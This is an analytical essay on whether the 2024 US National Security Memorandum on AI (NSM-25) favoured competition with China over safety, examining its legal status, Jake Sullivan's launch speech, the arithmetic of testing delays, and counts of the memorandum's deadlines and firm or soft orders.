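# Did the 2024 US National Security Memorandum on AI put winning the AI race ahead of safety?

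## The memorandum and the two ways of reading it

National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25) was the first US strategy for artificial intelligence (AI) in national security. President Joe Biden signed it on 24 October 2024, ordering the armed forces, the intelligence agencies and several civilian departments to help American companies stay ahead in AI, to use the most advanced models in defence and intelligence, and to build up the government's capacity to test those models for dangerous abilities. President Donald Trump rescinded it on 5 June 2026 and replaced it with his own memorandum.

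Readers have disagreed about the memorandum since Biden signed it. Some saw it as a shift from managing AI's risks to beating China. Others thought the race with China would have continued under any president, and that the memorandum was new in giving safety testing a permanent place inside the security agencies.

### An order to the government and to nobody else

A national security memorandum is a written instruction from the president to the executive branch. The name matters little. *Presidential Directives* (Congressional Research Service, 2019) explains that presidents have relied on such instructions since the Second World War and tend to rename them on taking office. George W. Bush signed National Security Presidential Directives, Barack Obama signed Presidential Policy Directives, and Trump in his first term signed National Security Presidential Memoranda, a name he has since brought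 back. The Constitution does not expressly grant the power to issue them. That power rests on an acceptance, going back to George Washington, that a president has to be able to manage the executive branch.

National security memoranda have the same legal force as executive orders. *Legal Effectiveness of a Presidential Directive, as Compared to an Executive Order* (2000), a Justice Department opinion written for the White House counsel, concluded that a directive's legal effect depends on its substance rather than its title, and that it stays in force after the president who issued it leaves office, until a later president acts. Unless Congress passes the substance of a memorandum as law, a later president can revoke it without congressional approval, as Shaw (2025) pointed out in *The National Security Memo on AI*, written for the Institute for Law & AI in the month Trump returned to office.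 Shaw added that a president could also leave the memorandum formally in force and quietly tell agency heads to stop carrying out parts of it.

Biden addressed the memorandum to 26 officials, from the Vice President to the director of the Defense Intelligence Agency. It bound them and their agencies, within existing law and the funding Congress provided. It gave no citizen or company a right to sue if an agency ignored it. It also placed no obligations on companies, unlike Executive Order 14110 of 30 October 2023, which led to the memorandum and used the Defense Production Act (a law that lets presidents direct private industry for national defence) to make AI developers report to the government.

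The memorandum came from that 2023 order. Section 4.8, printed in the Federal Register (2023), gave White House staff 270 days to submit a draft to the president, which put the deadline in late July 2024. The stated purpose was a coordinated approach to "managing AI's security risks". But the draft also had to guide the security agencies in the "continued adoption" of AI, with safeguards where people's rights or safety were at stake, and it had to direct action against the use of AI by adversaries. The mandate therefore covered adoption as well as safety from the start.

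### Three objectives and two companion documents

Section 2 of the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists three objectives. The United States must lead the world's development of "safe, secure, and trustworthy AI". It must use powerful AI, with appropriate safeguards, for national security. It must also work with allies on a stable and responsible system of international AI governance.

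The memorandum's first objective, to lead the development of safe AI, could mean being ahead in AI or making sure that it is safe. The memorandum includes measures for both under this objective. They include visas for foreign engineers, faster permits for data centres and protection against espionage, as well as tests of whether a frontier model (a general-purpose system near the cutting edge of performance) could help someone build a biological weapon.

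Two other documents belong to the package. One, the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024), came out on the same day and governs agencies' own use of AI. The Framework covers AI in national security systems, the government computer systems used for intelligence, military and related secret work. The ordinary federal rules on AI do not apply to these systems. The Framework forbids some uses and sets minimum safeguards for "high-impact" ones, in which the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision that carries serious risks. *The Biden Administration's National Security Memorandum on AI Explained*, an analysis by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, gives a practical reason for keeping the Framework separate, which is that a committee of deputies at the National Security Council could amend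 it, while the memorandum carried the president's signature. The memorandum is mostly about frontier models, whereas the Framework applies to AI of every kind, including older, narrower systems such as facial recognition.

The other companion is a classified annex. According to the public text, it covers sensitive matters, including countering adversaries' use of AI, and an official told reporters on a White House press call that it "primarily addresses adversary threats". In *Aram Gavoor on the Biden Administration's AI National Security Memo* (Frazier, Gavoor and Patja, 2024), the law professor Aram Gavoor, who had not seen the annex, understood it to concern export controls. Any judgement about the balance of the whole package has to allow for this annex, which outsiders cannot assess and which, by officials' description, leans towards rivalry.

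The main dates are these:

- 30 October 2023: Biden signs the 2023 order, whose section 4.8 requires the memorandum.
- 24 October 2024: the White House publishes the memorandum and the Framework, and National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan presents them in a speech at the National Defense University.
- 20 January 2025: Trump takes office and revokes the 2023 order. The memorandum stays in force.
- 23 January 2025: Trump orders a review of what agencies had done under the revoked order, as the trade outlet FedScoop reported.
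- 5 June 2026: Trump signs the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which rescinds the memorandum "and associated guidance".

The memorandum thus remained in effect for more than sixteen months after the order that called for it was revoked. This was legally possible because revoking the order did not revoke the memorandum. It is harder to tell whether the new administration also chose to keep it.

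### The competition reading

On this view, Biden put keeping ahead of China before managing AI's risks. The best evidence is the memorandum's stated reason for acting, which is that the government "risks losing ground to strategic competitors" if it does not move "with responsible speed" to use AI and to ensure that American AI is safe, secure and trustworthy. Safety is presented there as one of the things the country needs in order not to fall behind. The passage that introduces the testing programme likewise justifies testing as essential to realising AI's benefits and "to preserving United States AI leadership".

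Most of the text supports the same reading. The public version never mentions China, but CSIS judged that most of the document "details how the U.S. intends to outcompete China". On the press call, officials warned of "strategic surprise by our rivals, such as China" and said that the country must out-compete its adversaries. Biden's staff also modeled the memorandum on early Cold War strategy papers. CSIS names as one precedent NSC-68, the 1950 paper that recommended a massive arms build-up against the Soviet Union, but adds that the AI memorandum proposed nothing similar. The memorandum also required agencies to pursue AI adoption, while companies could decline to have their models tested.

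People who favour competition tended to read the memorandum this way and to approve of it. Castro (2024), in *National Security Reminds Policymakers What Is at Stake for the United States*, for the Center for Data Innovation, took it as proof that the administration was serious about the danger of losing the global AI race. Bill Drexel of the Center for a New American Security, a defence think tank, said in Just Security's *The U.S. National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024) that its measures on computing power, adoption and counterintelligence were "critical to maintaining the U.S. edge over China", but he faulted its international approach. The Lowy Institute, in Australia, saw in it a bipartisan consensus that would outlast the coming election.

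Drexel and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from AI, could agree that the memorandum leaned toward competition and still disagree about whether that was good. The institute welcomed the memorandum, but its *FLI Statement on White House National Security Memorandum* (2024) warned that a lack of cooperation would make international governance harder to build.

### The testing reading

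On the rival view, most of this is true but matters little, because every recent administration has wanted to beat China at AI. Biden was, on this view, the first president to make AI safety testing a standing duty of the security agencies. He told the Commerce Department to establish "an enduring capability" to lead voluntary pre-deployment testing, which checks a model for dangerous capabilities before its developer releases it. The department's AI Safety Institute (AISI), since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, was given the job. Biden also told the National Security Agency to develop classified tests for cyberattack risks, and the Energy Department to develop them for nuclear and radiological risks. A private laboratory would lack the secret knowledge needed to tell a dangerous answer from a harmless one in these areas.

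On this reading, the language of rivalry helps protect safety testing. An office that tests whether a model can help attack a power grid has support in both parties, while one that exists to protect consumers or civil rights is an easy target for the next president. Shaw made a similar argument in January 2025, predicting that Trump might keep most of the testing provisions because they focused on national security and forced nothing on companies. But making the testing voluntary also limits its power.

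Safety advocates lean towards this reading, with reservations. The Future of Life Institute called the memorandum "progress" but also asked the government to move from voluntary commitments to compulsory requirements. The Institute for Security and Technology, which studies the use of AI in nuclear command among other things, commended the memorandum outright in *IST Experts Weigh in on President Biden's Artificial Intelligence National Security Memorandum* (2024). CSIS supports both readings. It said that most of the text was about outcompeting China, but also that the safety sections gave the clearest account to date of how AI safety bears on US national security.

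The officials were no more consistent, and one of them supported both readings on the same press call. This official first described the memorandum's first objective as leading the development of safe, secure and trustworthy AI, and concluded from this that the memorandum was "a formal charter for the AI Safety Institute". A few sentences later, the same official summed up the principles and gave the first as "securing the U.S.'s lead on AI".

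### Two things called safety

By 2026 the memorandum, though a plan for winning the AI race, had come to be seen as a restraint. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) called it outdated and said it had burdened adoption with "ideological mandates". Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) described its posture as "cautious governance first". The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil-liberties group that otherwise has little in common with the Trump White House, published a protest titled *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026).

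How the memorandum is read depends partly on comparison with what replaced it. The word "safety" also covers two separate jobs, and the critics in 2026 had mainly one of them in mind.

The first job is to protect people from dangerous frontier models. A model, whoever runs it, could help someone make a chemical weapon or break into a hospital's computers, or could take harmful actions on its own. The remedy is to test models and tell their developers the results. The second job is to make sure that the government's own use of AI is reliable and lawful. An agency might rely on a faulty system to label someone a terrorist, or an analyst might trust a machine's output too readily. The remedy is rules for officials. A system that poses no weapons risk can still do great harm when an agency uses it to recognize faces or decide who may enter the country.

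The memorandum uses one definition of "AI safety" for both public safety and the government's own use of AI. It covers harm from malicious use, misapplication, failures, accidents and unintended behaviour. But the memorandum assigns the work separately. AISI was to test frontier models for risks to the public, while its responsibilities "do not extend" to judging whether a system is fit for the government's own national security use. Under the Framework, the agency that wanted the system was to make that judgment. The separation is not complete, since AISI's tests were also to address privacy and discrimination where appropriate, but a president could still strengthen one kind of safety and gut the other. Anyone who says that the memorandum put safety second, or that Trump ended its safety provisions, therefore has to say which kind they mean.

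### Three questions that evidence can settle

To put the AI race ahead of safety is to favor it when the two conflict. A document can pursue both aims without ranking them, and quoting its strongest statements about either one does not show that it ranked them. It helps to break the dispute into questions that can be answered.

The memorandum can be read for the aim that Biden and his staff gave as their reason for acting. The passages on losing ground to competitors favour the competition reading. But officials who wanted safety testing had every motive to present it to generals as a way to win, so the stated reasons show how the White House justified the policy, not what the policy was.

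Shaw counted more than 80 compulsory assignments to agencies, and these are better evidence of Biden's priorities than the memorandum's descriptive language. Their weight depends on who received them, the deadline, and how much room the agency has to do nothing. An order that an agency "shall" complete a test is firmer than an order that it "shall seek to develop" the means, or that it act "subject to private sector cooperation". The competition reading is stronger if the firm orders mostly concern adoption and the soft ones testing, but it loses its best argument from the text if testing got its share of firm orders.

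The last and hardest question is what the memorandum changed in practice. AISI already had voluntary testing agreements with companies before Biden signed it, so the memorandum did not necessarily cause the tests that followed. Biden also had only 88 days left in office. Tasks with a 90-day deadline were due on 22 January 2025, two days after he left, and AISI had until 22 April to pursue its first tests of two frontier models under the memorandum. Most of the work was therefore left to the next administration, which was free to cancel the orders.

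## The speech that launched the memorandum: does safety speed up adoption?

On the day Biden signed the memorandum, Jake Sullivan gave the White House's fullest public account of its reasons for the memorandum in a speech at the National Defense University in Washington. He told officers and officials at the National War College that they would have to carry it out "with no time to lose". Most of the speech was about going faster, but he also claimed that safety saves time, when one would expect it to slow things down. If he was right, winning the race and safety seldom conflict, so it hardly matters whether the memorandum put the race first.

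### The case for urgency

Sullivan said that AI differed from earlier technologies in three ways: it was developing faster, private companies were building it mostly without government money, and the experts he had consulted disagreed widely about what would come next. Some expected exponential growth within the decade, while others expected a plateau, after which most of the gains would come from applying existing systems. His case for urgency holds under either forecast, because agencies have to take up new systems every few months if progress continues, and the country that applies existing systems best has the advantage if it stalls.

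He said America had a lead, but "our lead is not guaranteed". Having the best models would not help if the armed forces and intelligence agencies were slow to use them. The country could have the best team and still "lose because we didn't put it on the field". Rivals who deployed first might turn AI against American forces and allies, and might erode advantages built over decades in space and under the sea. Agencies therefore had to deploy AI faster than their rivals, and start using the most advanced systems soon after companies developed them. He thought this was harder because the rivals were "unlikely to be bound by the same principles".

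That last remark creates a difficulty for him. If precautions take time and only one side takes them, that side falls behind.

### Why caution might be the slower course

Sullivan had two answers. The first was that the United States could not lead the world in AI if people did not trust its systems, so it had to test the most advanced models before their release. The second, which he called "a little bit counterintuitive", was that people who lack confidence in a system's safety and reliability are slower to experiment with it and adopt it. "Uncertainty breeds caution", he said. He compared AI with the early railroads, where safety standards had let trains run faster.

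CSIS added a mechanism that Sullivan had not mentioned. Staff in a large bureaucracy worry about their careers, and may avoid AI for fear of breaking a regulation they have never heard of. If they have a list of forbidden uses and a procedure for getting risky uses approved, they know what they are allowed to do. This could speed up adoption even if nobody tested the AI systems. But it is an argument for clear rules rather than strict ones, because a clear, permissive rulebook would reassure officials just as well, and a strict but vague one would make them more timid.

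Safeguards may also speed up adoption by earning the trust of AI companies. The government does not own the frontier models it wants to use, and a company that distrusts an agency can refuse to supply it. In *The AI Grand Bargain*, Buchanan and Collins (2025) describe the memorandum's guardrails against domestic surveillance and human rights abuses as essential to earning the trust of AI developers and the public. Both men worked on AI in Biden's White House, and Buchanan now advises AI companies, including Anthropic.

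All of this is plausible, but it may explain only a small part of the delay. CSIS listed hiring, contracting and cybersecurity procedures among the barriers to adoption, and noted that agencies had known about them for years and had struggled to reform them. Sullivan gave similar reasons in a summer 2025 podcast interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Jake Sullivan on Navigating AI Uncertainty and Managing Competition with China*. He blamed government culture and legal issues, particularly on classified systems, and admitted that he had used AI tools much less in office than afterwards. Knowing that a model is safe is of little help to an official who cannot get it onto a classified network. In the same interview, Sullivan summed up the memorandum as a message that America led at the frontier but was "behind the curve" in applying AI to national security, and had to move faster. He left safety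 out of that summary, which is some evidence for the competition reading.

The evidence that safety brings speed comes mostly from other technologies. In December 2024 Buchanan, then the White House Special Advisor for AI, defended the idea in a public conversation, transcribed in CSIS's *International AI Policy* (2024). His interviewer reported a complaint that the memorandum and the 2023 order read like the work of two different administrations. Buchanan replied that the same people had written both, and that the two seemed in tension only to people who thought safety slows a technology down. "You can go faster when you go safer", he said. He gave the examples of aviation and the early railroads, which had many accidents until companies and the government agreed on safety standards, after which accidents fell and trains went faster.

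The railroad comparison is weaker than it sounds. Buchanan and Collins cite standard track gauges, rules for air brakes and requirements for coupling cars. Better brakes let a train run faster because it can stop in time, and a standard gauge mainly lets one company's cars run on another's track. Testing an AI model provides neither benefit. It may find a fault, but somebody still has to repair it or decide to live with it. The railroad measures were also government requirements, whereas AISI's testing was voluntary, so the comparison better suits the Framework's safeguards for agencies.

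### When testing saves time

Some simple arithmetic shows when Sullivan's claim is true. The example is illustrative and its numbers are invented.

Suppose that an agency wants to have a new system in service for as many months as possible. Testing it first takes t months. If the system fails in the field, the agency suspends it for D months. The chance of such a failure is p0 without testing and p1 with it. An agency that skips the test can expect to lose p0 × D months to suspensions. An agency that tests loses t months for certain, and can expect to lose another p1 × D. Testing therefore saves time only if

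(p0 − p1) × D > t

which is the same as saying that p0 must be greater than p1 + t/D.

Suppose testing takes two months and lowers the chance of failure to 5%, and a failure leads to a twelve-month suspension. Testing then saves time on average if the chance of failure without it exceeds about 22%. A system with a 40% chance of failing would lose an average of 4.8 months untested and 2.6 months tested. If the chance were only 10%, the average loss would be 1.2 months without testing and still 2.6 with it, so testing would delay the agency by 1.4 months.

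The threshold moves a great deal with the length of the test and of the suspension:

| Case | Test (t) | Suspension (D) | Testing saves time if p0 exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 2 months | 12 months | 22% |
| Quick test | half a month | 12 months | 9% |
| Slow test | 6 months | 12 months | 55% |
| Short suspension | 2 months | 3 months | 72% |

Sullivan told his audience that high standards "will not slow us down", but that is false as a general statement. It is true of unreliable systems when the tests are quick and a failure would put the system out of use for a long time. An agency or rival army that keeps its systems running despite failures saves little time by testing them.

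The calculation understates Sullivan's case because it leaves out the hesitation he was talking about. Suppose that officials would put off using an untested system for h months, and that a successful test would end their doubts. The condition becomes (p0 − p1) × D + h > t. For the fairly sound system above, testing then saves time if it removes more than 1.4 months of hesitation, or about six weeks. That much hesitation is plausible in a large government department. But some of the faster adoption may come from the clear rules that CSIS described, which could remove part of the same hesitation without a two-month test.

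Sullivan observed that AI systems were advancing "every few months", so an agency that tests each version for two months after its release will always be at least two months behind. In October 2026 he put the American lead over China in frontier AI at about six months, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026). A rival that deployed its own models at once would make up a third of that lead while the agency tested. Testing before release avoids much of this delay because it can happen while the developer is still preparing the model. But the agency would still have to test whether the system was fit for its own use.

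### Harms that cost the agency no time

In the example, D counts only the months that the agency loses. A system might wrongly mark some travellers as security threats. If those travellers never learn why officials stopped them, they cannot complain effectively, and the agency may never suspend the system. D is then close to zero, and an agency that cared only about speed would not test the system, even though the harm to travellers is the best reason to test it.

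Secrecy makes such cases more likely. Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, told Just Security that national security AI is a "double black box", because agencies use opaque algorithms in secret operations. Faiza Patel of the Brennan Center, a legal institute that works on civil liberties, objected in the same collection that the work the two documents ordered would go on "almost entirely behind closed doors". Patel noted that the high-impact uses included watchlists and decisions about asylum. People affected by those decisions have little power to make an agency stop.

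Sullivan did say that the country had to protect privacy, civil rights and freedom from bias. But the reason he developed at length was that acting responsibly is "profoundly in our self-interest", and self-interest gives an agency no reason to prevent harms that don't affect it. The argument is also politically risky. If officials defend safeguards because they speed adoption, anyone who can show that a safeguard slows adoption has a case for dropping it. The Trump White House made this kind of case in 2026, when it said that the memorandum had burdened adoption.

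Sometimes the safe course is not to use a system at all. The Framework forbids certain uses, and a ban does not speed up adoption of those uses, though it may encourage officials to go ahead with permitted ones. The arithmetic above is based on the assumption that testing makes a system more reliable, but a test can also show that a system fails often and that nobody knows how to fix it. The agency should then not use the system, even if a less careful rival is using something similar.

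Both men have since conceded part of this. Buchanan and Collins write that if a single user of AI could cause catastrophic harm, the government would have to consider sweeping regulation "even if that slows innovation". Sullivan (2026), in *The Tech High Ground*, repeats the argument of his speech almost word for word, and adds that people who think safety holds America back "have it backward". He says this about international standards and testing AI systems before their release. But he writes that holding the military's own use of AI to law and values will make military competition "more challenging", since rivals are unlikely to accept the same limits, and that the United States should do it anyway.

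In 2024 he had promised that both would speed up adoption. The later position is easier to defend. Testing can often save more time than it takes, but limits on what the government may do with AI will sometimes cause delays, and anyone who wants them has to defend them on the grounds that they are right.

### Winning and talking

Sullivan ended his speech by telling the officers that "we will win the competition for the 21st century". Brianna Rosen, a fellow at Oxford who had served on the National Security Council staff, responded to the phrase in Just Security the next day. She found the speech as revealing as the memorandum, which she described as "a call to action" more than a call for restraint. She wrote that talk of winning would not help build bridges to China and the rest of the world, and so would not make global AI governance a reality. She also thought it left little room for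 humility. She recalled another speech at the same university more than a decade before (probably Barack Obama's in 2013, on drone strikes), when the government had also believed it could control new technologies without giving up its values.

Rosen described Sullivan's emphasis fairly, although Sullivan did speak about cooperation. He mentioned the talks on AI risk that American and Chinese officials had held in Geneva that May, said that the United States "should always be willing to engage in dialogue" with China about the technology, and noted that China had co-sponsored an American resolution on AI at the United Nations. But he spent only a few sentences on this and proposed no further meeting. He went straight on to China's use of AI for repression, and then spent longer on how to keep other countries from depending on Chinese technology.

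It is harder to say whether the emphasis did any damage. The following month, Biden and President Xi Jinping still reached a modest agreement, stating jointly that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This is weak evidence that Sullivan's language did no harm, because by his own account the statement had taken more than a year to negotiate, and most of the work came before the speech. That account, *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (Sullivan, 2026), also gives some support to Rosen's worry. Sullivan calls the Chinese "inherently sceptical" of American proposals to reduce risk, and a promise to win the century will not reassure an official in Beijing who already suspects that such proposals are a tactic.

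Sullivan has changed his language more than his policy. In the 2025 interview with The Cognitive Revolution, he still wanted the United States to win the race to very powerful AI. He recommended that the United States and China "compete like hell" while keeping enough guardrails and diplomacy to avoid war, and he doubted that any grand bargain could end the rivalry. Asked whether stability would require both countries to give up seeking strategic dominance, he did not answer directly, saying that some ambiguity was better for now. In the essay on AI risk, he wrote that it would be "deeply irresponsible" for the two countries to race ahead without talking to each other about the dangers. By the spring of 2026, in *The Tech High Ground*, he called the image of a race to a finish line "misleading and counterproductive". He wrote that the goal was not simply to "beat" China, but he still wanted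 an American advantage, partly because it would give Washington more leverage in negotiating agreements on risk.

He went further at Harvard in October 2026. The Harvard Crimson reported him saying that perhaps the most important race of all was "avoiding a race to the bottom", in which each country is so intent on beating the other that neither takes the necessary safety steps.

This is hard to reconcile with what he told the War College. If safety measures sped up the country that took them, a country bent on winning would take them eagerly, and there would be no race to the bottom to avoid. Perhaps leaders wrongly believe safety will slow them down, and Sullivan means his old argument to correct them. But some measures do slow the country that takes them. Checking that a logistics program works may well save the army time, but holding back a dangerous model delays the country that does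 it, while everyone shares in the added safety. Neither country therefore has much reason to do it alone. Sullivan told the Harvard audience that China was not yet ready for an agreement on "pacing the frontier", but he did not believe the two countries would get through this period without diplomacy.

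## The text: where the memorandum placed its tasks

Sullivan's claim that safety and speed go together also appears in section 1(f) of the memorandum. Biden warned there that the United States could lose ground to strategic competitors by being slow to adopt AI or by failing to make American AI safe.

The next sentence makes the reverse claim, that giving up the country's technological edge would "erode safety, human rights, and democratic norms worldwide". Section 3 adds that American leadership lets like-minded countries work together to reduce the risks of misuse and accidents. The memorandum therefore treats safety and the technological lead as protecting each other, and anyone who accepts this has little reason to ask which comes first.

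Winning the AI race and keeping AI safe can still conflict, as when a company holds back a dangerous model while its rivals carry on. Section 1(f) has no rule for such a case, which is why both sides of the debate can quote it.

### How readers judged the balance

Most early readers thought competition dominated. Axios' *White House lays out AI national security guidance* (2024) reported that the memorandum was meant "to preserve the U.S. competitive edge against China". In *Statement from National Economic Advisor Lael Brainard on National Security Memorandum (NSM)*, Brainard (2024), the head of Biden's National Economic Council, concluded from it that keeping the lead in the most advanced models would be vital to national security in the coming years.

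The most relevant judgement comes from CSIS, which wrote that most of the memorandum details how the United States intends to outcompete China. CSIS was discussing how analysts in China and Russia would read the text, and it went on to contrast this material with provisions that might complement past and future overtures to Beijing. So it was saying that the memorandum dealt more with rivalry than with negotiation, not that the measures on rivalry outweighed those on testing, which it described elsewhere as a significant focus.

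Paul Scharre, executive vice president of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), made a similar remark in *Noteworthy* (2024), a line-by-line commentary by CNAS researchers. He wrote that much of the memorandum was about the risk of falling behind competitors and the need to speed up the government's adoption of AI. He was praising one sentence that he thought departed from that emphasis, in which Biden acknowledged that AI could do harm even when nobody intended any.

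The section lengths only partly support these judgements. In the official 21-page printing, the measures on talent, computing and espionage fill about three pages, and those on adopting AI in the agencies fill nearly four. Safety and testing fill about five, and safeguards on the government's own use of AI fill a little over three. The claim that "most of the document" is about outcompeting China holds only if testing and safeguards count as ways of competing. Biden's staff did present them that way, but accepting that description would prejudge whether safety came second.

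Word counts are also a poor guide to the memorandum's priorities. Justin Hendrix, the editor of Tech Policy Press, counted terms for Just Security and found "safety" 45 times, "human rights" 22, "privacy" 20, "civil liberties" 18, and "civil rights" and "democratic values" 16 times each. One string of terms, "human rights, civil rights, civil liberties, privacy, and safety", appears seven times, and he considered it close to boilerplate. He thought the repetition made it easy to forget that the memorandum's purpose was to prepare bureaucracies to build AI into military, intelligence and police work.

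Counting words about competition shows that he was right to distrust the method. The memorandum uses the word "competitors" six times and "China" never, but nobody would conclude from this that its drafters had little interest in competing with China. Hendrix's refrain also covers only one kind of safety. Nearly all of its seven appearances concern the government's own conduct, and none is in the section on testing frontier models.

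Other readers had a different impression of the text. Brandon Pugh of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, wrote in the same collection that guardrails, evaluation and risk management were a common theme. He worried that the United States might restrict itself too much, since China would not respect American limits. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who worries far more than Pugh about dangerous AI, went through the memorandum section by section in *AI #88* and headed his part on safety "It's not where we'd like, but it's there at all".

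### Counting the deadlines

One way to assess the memorandum's priorities is to count the tasks that Biden gave a deadline. This count includes orders that require an agency or official to act within a set number of days "of the date of this memorandum". Each separately numbered or lettered order counts once, even if it is part of a larger programme. The count excludes orders with no deadline and orders whose deadline runs from some other event, such as the requirement that agencies send AISI their test results within 30 days of finishing a test.

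Applied to sections 3 to 5 of the official text, where the White House set out its substantive policies, the rule gives 26 tasks.

| Part | Subject | Tasks with a deadline | Days allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | Talent and computing | 4 | 90 to 180 |
| 3.2 | Protection against foreign spying | 2 | 90 to 180 |
| 3.3 | Safety and testing | 13 | 120 to 540 |
| 4.1 | Adoption of AI by the agencies | 4 | 30 to 210 |
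| 4.2 | Safeguards on the agencies' use | 2 | 150 to 180 |
| 5 | International governance | 1 | 120 |
| Total | | 26 | 30 to 540 |

Thirteen of the tasks, or half, fall under safety and testing. Ten of these concern testing models, including guidance, benchmarks and reports on the results, and the other three concern the misuse of biological and chemical research. Including the two tasks on safeguards would bring the safety total to 15. Ten tasks cover talent, computing, counterintelligence and adoption.

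The result depends somewhat on the counting rule. Some tasks are stages of the same project. The Energy Department's testing of AI for nuclear risks accounts for three, classified testing for chemical and biological threats for two, and a working group on buying AI for another two. If each project counts once, safety's lead shrinks to 12 tasks against nine for adoption. Section 6, which deals with coordination and reporting, has four more deadlines, for 30 in all. Counting all four as adoption is generous to the view that the memorandum put competition first. It makes the totals 15 for safety and 14 for adoption, or 12 and 13 with the projects merged. Safety's lead is therefore fragile, but even in the last count it has nearly half the tasks. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that Biden added testing to the memorandum only for show.

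Even Castro, who favours competition, thought the memorandum's strongest actions were those under its first objective. Section 3, which implements that objective, contains 19 of the 26 tasks, including 13 on safety.

The deadlines count against both readings. Only one of the 26 fell due while Biden was president. It gave the Defense Department and the Director of National Intelligence 30 days to set up the working group on buying AI. The earliest deadlines on testing came on 21 February 2025, a month after he left office. The last deadline, for guidance on computer-based biological and chemical research, was 17 April 2026, seven weeks before Trump rescinded the memorandum. Every task therefore came due while the memorandum was in force, but almost all came due too late for Biden to make sure they were done.

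### Firm orders and soft ones

Four of the 26 tasks with deadlines are worded so loosely that they may require very little of the agencies responsible, and all four are in the section on safety and testing. AISI was to "pursue" tests of two frontier models, but only "subject to private sector cooperation". The Energy Department was to "seek to develop" a way to test for nuclear risks. The National Science Foundation was to "seek to convene" universities and publishers to discuss standards for publishing risky biological models. Several departments were to support biosecurity tools "as appropriate".

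The most weakly worded orders include the two at the centre of the testing programme, which supports the reading that the memorandum put competition ahead of safety. A fifth order is firm only in its wording. The Energy Department had to "complete" a first nuclear evaluation within 180 days, but it needed a test that it had only been told to try to build and a model that someone had to provide.

The other safety tasks were firm orders. The National Security Agency "shall develop" classified tests for cyberattack risks, without the qualifier "seek to", and AISI "shall issue" guidance to developers. Even without the five weakly worded orders, safety and testing have eight tasks, more than any other part of the memorandum.

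The dated tasks on competition are also firm, but most require only written reports, which an agency can produce without changing anything. On talent and computing, Biden ordered an analysis of the labour market, an assessment of the industry's advantages, a meeting about visas, and one pilot project on computing. On counterintelligence, he ordered a review of priorities and a list of weak points in the supply chain.

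### What a count cannot show

The more important measures on competition have no deadline. Three departments were to use "all available legal authorities" to bring foreign experts to the United States. The White House Chief of Staff's office was to coordinate faster permits for data centres and power lines. Agencies using AI on secret systems were to take all appropriate steps to speed up its approval. None of these measures appears in the table, though any of them could matter more than several reports. Shaw's count of more than 80 assignments suggests that well over half of the memorandum's orders lack a deadline like those in the table.

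Biden meant the work on both competition and safety to last. Eight standing duties carry the phrase "on an ongoing basis". Six of them concern competition or adoption, and the two on safety give supporting roles to the Department of Homeland Security. That count supports the view that competition came first. But the most important order on testing, which requires the Commerce Department to establish an "enduring capability" to lead it, also has no deadline. And of the 26 dated tasks, five recur after the first deadline, and four of those concern safety or safeguards, including yearly reports to the president by AISI and the Energy Department.

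The count also leaves out money. All the orders were subject to funding from Congress. In a collection of reactions published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET, 2024), CSET researcher Colin Shea-Blymyer counted eight deliverables due within a year for which AISI was wholly or partly responsible, and warned that the institute lacked significant funding or staff. Thirteen tasks may amount to less than four well-staffed ones if too few people are available to do them.

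The measures for industry had the same weakness. Vivek Chilukuri, also writing for CNAS, noted that investing in research, reforming immigration and modernising security institutions usually require an act of Congress. CSIS read the word "coordinate" in the order on permits as tacitly admitting that much of the power lay with Congress and with state and local governments. But it also thought that giving the job to the Chief of Staff's office, rather than to the Energy Department alone, showed that the matter was a high priority for the White House. A task's importance can depend on who has to do it, which a count of tasks doesn't measure.

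Outsiders cannot enforce the memorandum's tasks. A deadline in a presidential memorandum binds officials only as long as the president or his staff care about it. Ashley Deeks observed in Just Security that agencies had to report to the president or the National Security Advisor but not to Congress, which might have noticed a missed deadline.

The memorandum also has a classified annex. Section 6 requires agencies to account for their "taskings in all sections of this memorandum", including the annex, so the annex contains orders of its own. If those orders are numerous, the memorandum and annex together favour competition more than the public tasks alone do.

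The categories also overlap. One of AISI's tasks under safety was to find ways to measure models' ability in science, mathematics, programming and general reasoning. Such tests can reveal a danger, but they can also help the Pentagon decide which model to buy or show how far ahead American companies are. On the other side, the working group on buying AI had to recommend objective measures of safety as well as faster contracts. The count shows where Biden placed the work and how much of it he scheduled, but not which purpose would have guided the people who did it.

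### Where the text settles a conflict

A few clauses come closer to ranking the two aims, because they deal with cases where an agency or company cannot have both.

Government testing is voluntary, so a developer that does not want to wait for a test can refuse it, which puts speed ahead of safety. For required safeguards that get in the way of an agency's work, section 4.2 tells agencies to set up waivers that balance the safeguard against "critical agency missions and operations". An agency may then put its mission first, though it has to justify doing so. But section 4.2 also puts safety first for some uses, by requiring a list of those that agencies must not attempt because the risk is unacceptable.

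The competition reading is therefore strongest on frontier models, where the text lets companies decide whether to cooperate, and weaker on the government's own use of AI. This is a problem for the testing reading, which treats the work on frontier models as the memorandum's main achievement. Biden assigned more tasks to that work than to any other, but gave it the least power over anyone who refused to take part.

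### Was it a pivot?

Readers who call the memorandum a pivot to competition are right only if Biden's earlier policy was mainly about managing risks.

On 7 October 2022, two years before the memorandum, the Commerce Department issued binding rules restricting China's ability to buy advanced chips, build supercomputers and make advanced chips of its own. A company needed a licence to supply a Chinese-owned factory making chips above set technical thresholds, and could expect a refusal. Officials quoted in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) cited military uses, including weapons of mass destruction and faster military decisions, as well as human rights abuses. They added that China wanted to lead the world in AI by 2030.

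At a briefing six days later, the bureau connected the rules with Sullivan's September speech, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2022). In that speech, Sullivan said that the United States must "maintain as large of a lead as possible" in key technologies. Sullivan presented the memorandum in 2024, so he had set out its competitive aim two years earlier.

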